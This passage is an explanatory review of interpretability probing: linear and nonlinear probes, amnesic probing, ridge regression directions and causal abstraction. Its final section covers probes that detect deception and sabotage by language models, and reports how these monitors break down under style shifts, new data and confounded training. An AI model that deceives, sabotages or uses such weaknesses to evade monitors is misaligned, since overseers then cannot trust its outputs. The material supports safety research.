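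Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the choice of label. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a network that calculates gravity and has a unit that encodes the squared distance between two objects. The unit is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law, but a nonlinear representation of distance. In their survey, Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property.

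This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any failed linear probe by looking for a better label. The Othello result is convincing because the new label follows from the rules of the game and the intervention confirmed it. A label found by trying many alternatives would need similar support.

### Where nonlinear probes help and where they do not

Lee and Kondor tested degree-2 probes on subject–verb agreement, which depends on whether two words match in number. In three sizes of the language model Pythia, they trained 30 linear probes on single words and combined the scores for a subject and a verb. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A linear combination scored 0.733 to 0.755, depending on the model. Adding one product of two weighted sums raised the range to 0.901–0.955, a gain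 of 16.8 to 20.0 points.

This is a large gain, but the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network could not have computed whether they agreed. The probe made that comparison itself. The result shows that the activations contain the information needed to check agreement, in a form that one multiplication can combine, but it doesn't show that the network represents agreement.

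Evidence from a reasoning model is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B before it began answering mathematics problems. One set of probes predicted whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right. Another set predicted its success rate on separate competition problems.

| Reasoning effort | Majority answer right, linear (AUROC) | Majority answer right, MLP (AUROC) | Success rate, linear (rank correlation) | Success rate, MLP (rank correlation) |
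|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the first task that longer reasoning preserves the signal but makes it less linear. That conclusion rests mainly on the results at high effort, since the MLP was slightly worse than the linear probe at medium effort. The second task shows why a low MLP score does not necessarily mean that information is missing. A large enough MLP can closely imitate any linear probe, so when it scores lower than one on the same activations, the cause is its training or overfitting.

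*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for truthfulness on three language models, in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. Across 18 comparisons, the MLP improved AUROC by at most 0.030, and in one case it lowered AUROC from 0.893 to 0.699.

Nadaf found a stronger case for nonlinear probes. On the first-letter task, where the MLP probe did well, two linear decoders had the right answer among their top ten predictions only 8.1% of the time. One applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer, and the other first passes the activations through a trained affine map. Across all models and tasks, the MLP recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where the model's output weights could not decode it but an intervention could still produce it. Unlike the MLP, neither linear decoder was trained on these tasks, so a linear probe trained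 on them might have recovered some of the answers too.

When both kinds of probe fail, the information is more likely to be missing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, encodes spatial relations in sentences. At the last layer, a linear probe scored 0.066 on spatial relations and an MLP scored only 0.086. A linear probe given only the set of words in the sentence scored 0.359. The paper concludes that the model loses the relation rather than storing it nonlinearly. A different nonlinear probe could still overturn this, but the wide gap between the MLP and the word-only probe makes the conclusion plausible.

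### When a linear probe succeeds too easily

A linear probe can also succeed on a property that the network does not store along a line. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so a linear classifier could identify every day correctly without revealing the circular arrangement.

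*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) raises the more general objection that a linear probe can succeed on a wide network that has learned nothing about the property being probed. If a layer computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. The untrained layers of Alain and Bengio's digit network improved probe scores in a similar way.

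To address this, they predict in both directions. Forward prediction is ordinary linear probing, which predicts the properties from the activations. Reverse prediction uses a weighted sum of the properties to predict the activations. Both are scored by R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. A high reverse R² means the chosen properties explain most of the variation in the layer. A low one means most of the variation is either unrelated to them or depends on them nonlinearly.

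To test this, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables at random and passed them through 256 fixed random waves and then a small network. In an untrained network, forward R² approached 1 once the layer had about 100 units, but reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They then trained the network to report the two variables through a linear readout. With 1,024 units, reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.78 without it. Forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. A plausible reason is that reading a variable from a direction with little variation requires large weights, so the penalty encourages more variation along the directions that encode the variables.

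Nanda and colleagues' linear probe was at most 37% accurate on an untrained Othello network with 512 activations per layer, so width alone does not explain the probe's success with "mine" and "yours".

Pretrained vision models fall between the two extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated drawings of people and animals and probed the image model DINOv3 for 12 position variables. Forward R² was 0.88, but reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. Because 12 variables can linearly explain only part of a layer's variation, they also calculated the highest possible reverse R². In one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of that ceiling and the untrained copy 5%. No pretrained model in the study exceeded 53% of the ceiling on any dataset. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse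 R² (0.169 against 0.257).

These results show that a linear probe's success is a poor measure of how much of a layer is devoted to a property, but they do not show that the property lacks a direction of its own. If a layer stored 1,000 independent properties along perpendicular directions of equal strength, the raw reverse R² for each would be only 0.001. Comparing the score with the ceiling corrects for this case, but a property stored along a weak direction would still score low. So would a property that the network stores faithfully along a curve, because reverse prediction is linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest using methods that allow for curvature to distinguish a property stored along a curve from unrelated variation.

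## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe can sometimes decode a property from a network's activations even though the property has no effect on the network's output, as with the board in the one-layer Othello network. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the network uses the property.

### Reading a property that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a chosen property, tense, was useless for the task. The task was natural language inference, where a network receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard collection of sentence pairs and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network choose between the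 three answers. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection.

They then trained a probe, a small MLP, to tell past from present tense in other sentences. With the network it decoded best, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing scores 50%. The verbs in the probe's test sentences were absent from its training sentences, so it could not have memorized their tenses. Results were similar when the probe predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

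Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words at the network's input. Ravichander and colleagues had started from embeddings that others had trained on large amounts of text. When they started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on a network trained for one task may therefore mostly detect information that came from training on an earlier task.

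The control was imperfect, because the rule for sorting sentences by tense matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data, though they are unlikely to explain why the two accuracies were almost equal. The experiment is strong evidence that a probe can accurately read a property that the network does not use. It does not show whether the networks with ordinary training used tense, which could have helped them.

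### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property. They removed the property from BERT's last layer and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

They began by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the property along a single direction w of length 1, the removal step replaces the activations h with

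h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Here w·h is the position of h along the direction w. After the step, every input has position zero along w, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Other directions may still carry the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on h′, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. A probe with many labels has one direction for each, so each round removes 45 directions for the 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags.

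They then passed what was left to BERT's word-prediction step. Removing any directions loses some information, so they also measured accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94.1% on the text used for the first three properties below and 94.0% on the text used for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
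|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing fine part-of-speech information reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags again and retrained the word-prediction step, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that most of the drop came from losing the tags. Removing information about where phrases end did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could read that information well above the 58.5% expected from guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the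 last one.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy started so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase-end information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase ends slightly in the task it was trained for.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property, but six cases are too few to establish a general rule. The drops are also hard to compare, because the procedure removes more directions for properties with more labels. For dependency labels, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and supplying the labels again restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so it had destroyed other information too. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read,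 and a network with further nonlinear layers might still use what remains.

### When a probe finds the wrong direction

Another common test is to move the activations along a probe's direction and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the network may not use the property, or the probe may have found a poor direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the second explanation is likely for a common kind of probe.

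Their probes predict a number, such as a year, from a weighted sum of activations. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently in the linear sense. The weight on each component is then

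w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples, the variance measures how much the activations vary along that component, and cov is their covariance with the target.

Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, this covariance is divided by the variance σᵥ², so the weight is typically σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which is larger for components that vary less. With n = 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, which is 100 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to the denominator and reduces the weight from 1.1 to about 0.0001.

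Emneby and colleagues tested whether probes find directions that the network uses, with Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. They took pairs of people, replaced the first person's position along a direction with the second person's, and asked the model in which decade the first was born. Earlier work had found a direction for birth year that affects the model's answers, so a failed intervention would point to a problem with the probe. The intervention error is the squared difference between the model's average predicted decade and the second person's true decade. They compared two probes with a direction trained to make this intervention work.

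| Direction | Probe error | Intervention error | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe had the lowest error on the data used to fit it, but moving activations along its direction gave 13.7, the same as leaving them alone. The ridge probe predicted less accurately but came close to the direction trained on interventions.

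Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem here, because the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new data, even though its direction had almost no effect on the output. Accuracy on new examples therefore can't reliably replace an intervention.

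The remedy has limits. Emneby and colleagues tried several ridge penalties and kept the one with the best intervention results, so the ridge probe's direction did not come from decoding alone. The theory covers regression probes, whereas most probes are classifiers, and the experiment used only one large language model. The results still show that a failed intervention along one probe's direction is weak evidence that a network does not use a property. Amnesic probing is less exposed to this problem because it keeps removing directions until linear probes can no longer decode the property.

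A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features aligned only with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

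Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features for their estimated influence on the answer, which accounts for part of the contrast. When they selected features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features still had a larger effect than random ones, so the probe's direction gave some information, though imperfect, about what the network used.

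### When a probe misses what drives the output

The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects in simple images. The model divides an image into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and computes its answer from an extra list called the CLS token.

Huang and Chang ran the model on an image with two objects and on a copy with one of them removed. They then copied the activations of the remaining object's patches from the first run to the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, so the copied activations must have carried some information about the total count. Yet linear probes predicted the count poorly from such patches in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the patches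 no longer affected the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers.

The two tests measured slightly different things. The probes were scored on the exact count, while the intervention only had to move the answer from one to two. A patch could carry a rough signal that there is more than one object, which would be enough for the intervention to work but not for a probe to identify the count. In images with three or four objects, copying patches often moved the answer toward the right count without reaching it, which fits this explanation. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, and Huang and Chang did not try nonlinear probes. In this experiment, a low probe score was therefore poor evidence that the patches had no influence, and it did not show that the information was undecodable.

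### Interventions need assumptions too

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. They pick a variable in the algorithm and run the network on two inputs. They then take the part of one run's activations that is supposed to represent the variable, copy it into the other run, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. To find that part, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of numbers in which certain entries stand for the variable. Emneby and colleagues used a linear version of this method to find their direction trained on interventions.

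Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all sentences can.
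- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them. It can then rearrange the activations so that each swap leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The perfect match comes from the map rather than the network, much as a strong probe can solve a task that the network has not solved.

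In experiments, flexible maps also matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. In Pythia language models with random weights, interventions using a nonlinear map produced the algorithm's predicted output 100% of the time. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

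The result revives the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Tiago Pimentel, who argued for the strongest available probe in 2020, is a co-author of the paper, which compares choosing an alignment map to choosing a probe. One possible safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not seen in training. Linear maps also followed the model's progress at the task more closely during training. Sutter and colleagues treat this as a reason to favour linear maps, but admit that they have no formal justification for doing so.

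Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". Using a linear map, they found a direction in Pythia-1B that appeared to implement this rule. The direction combined one that separates masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated one that makes plural verbs more likely. Copying the model's activation along the combined direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man therefore favoured a plural verb, even though the model does not normally connect gender with verb number.

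The same problem arose with a more plausible algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map seemed to locate the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Copying had suggested that the model used the two dimensions the map found, but removing them lowered its accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggested that it depended on them very little. Removal is not decisive either, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but using both tests makes a false match easier to detect.

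### Detectors need prediction, not use

Whether the model uses the direction a probe reads matters less when the probe's purpose is detection, because a probe that reliably predicts deception is useful either way. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B, and their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence, and results on new kinds of data have supported their caution. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed, though training on varied styles restored about 0.98. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception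 Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios, and it scored only 0.606 to 0.874 on three other datasets. They then restricted the probe to principal components that a language model had judged likely to generalize. On one dataset this closed 78% of the gap to the best selection of components they could find, and on another it closed 25%.

A probe can also learn the wrong property if its training data never separates that property from the right one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and a rival the opposite. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the required answer are always the same, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation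 scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to avoid this problem with about 163,000 varied transcripts. Their best probe reached 0.987 at detecting sabotage in simulated tasks, and performance was still improving as they added data. On most of the larger models, linear probes came close to more complex probes that read many layers and tokens together, but on Kimi K3 the linear probes scored 0.89 and the more complex ones 0.98.
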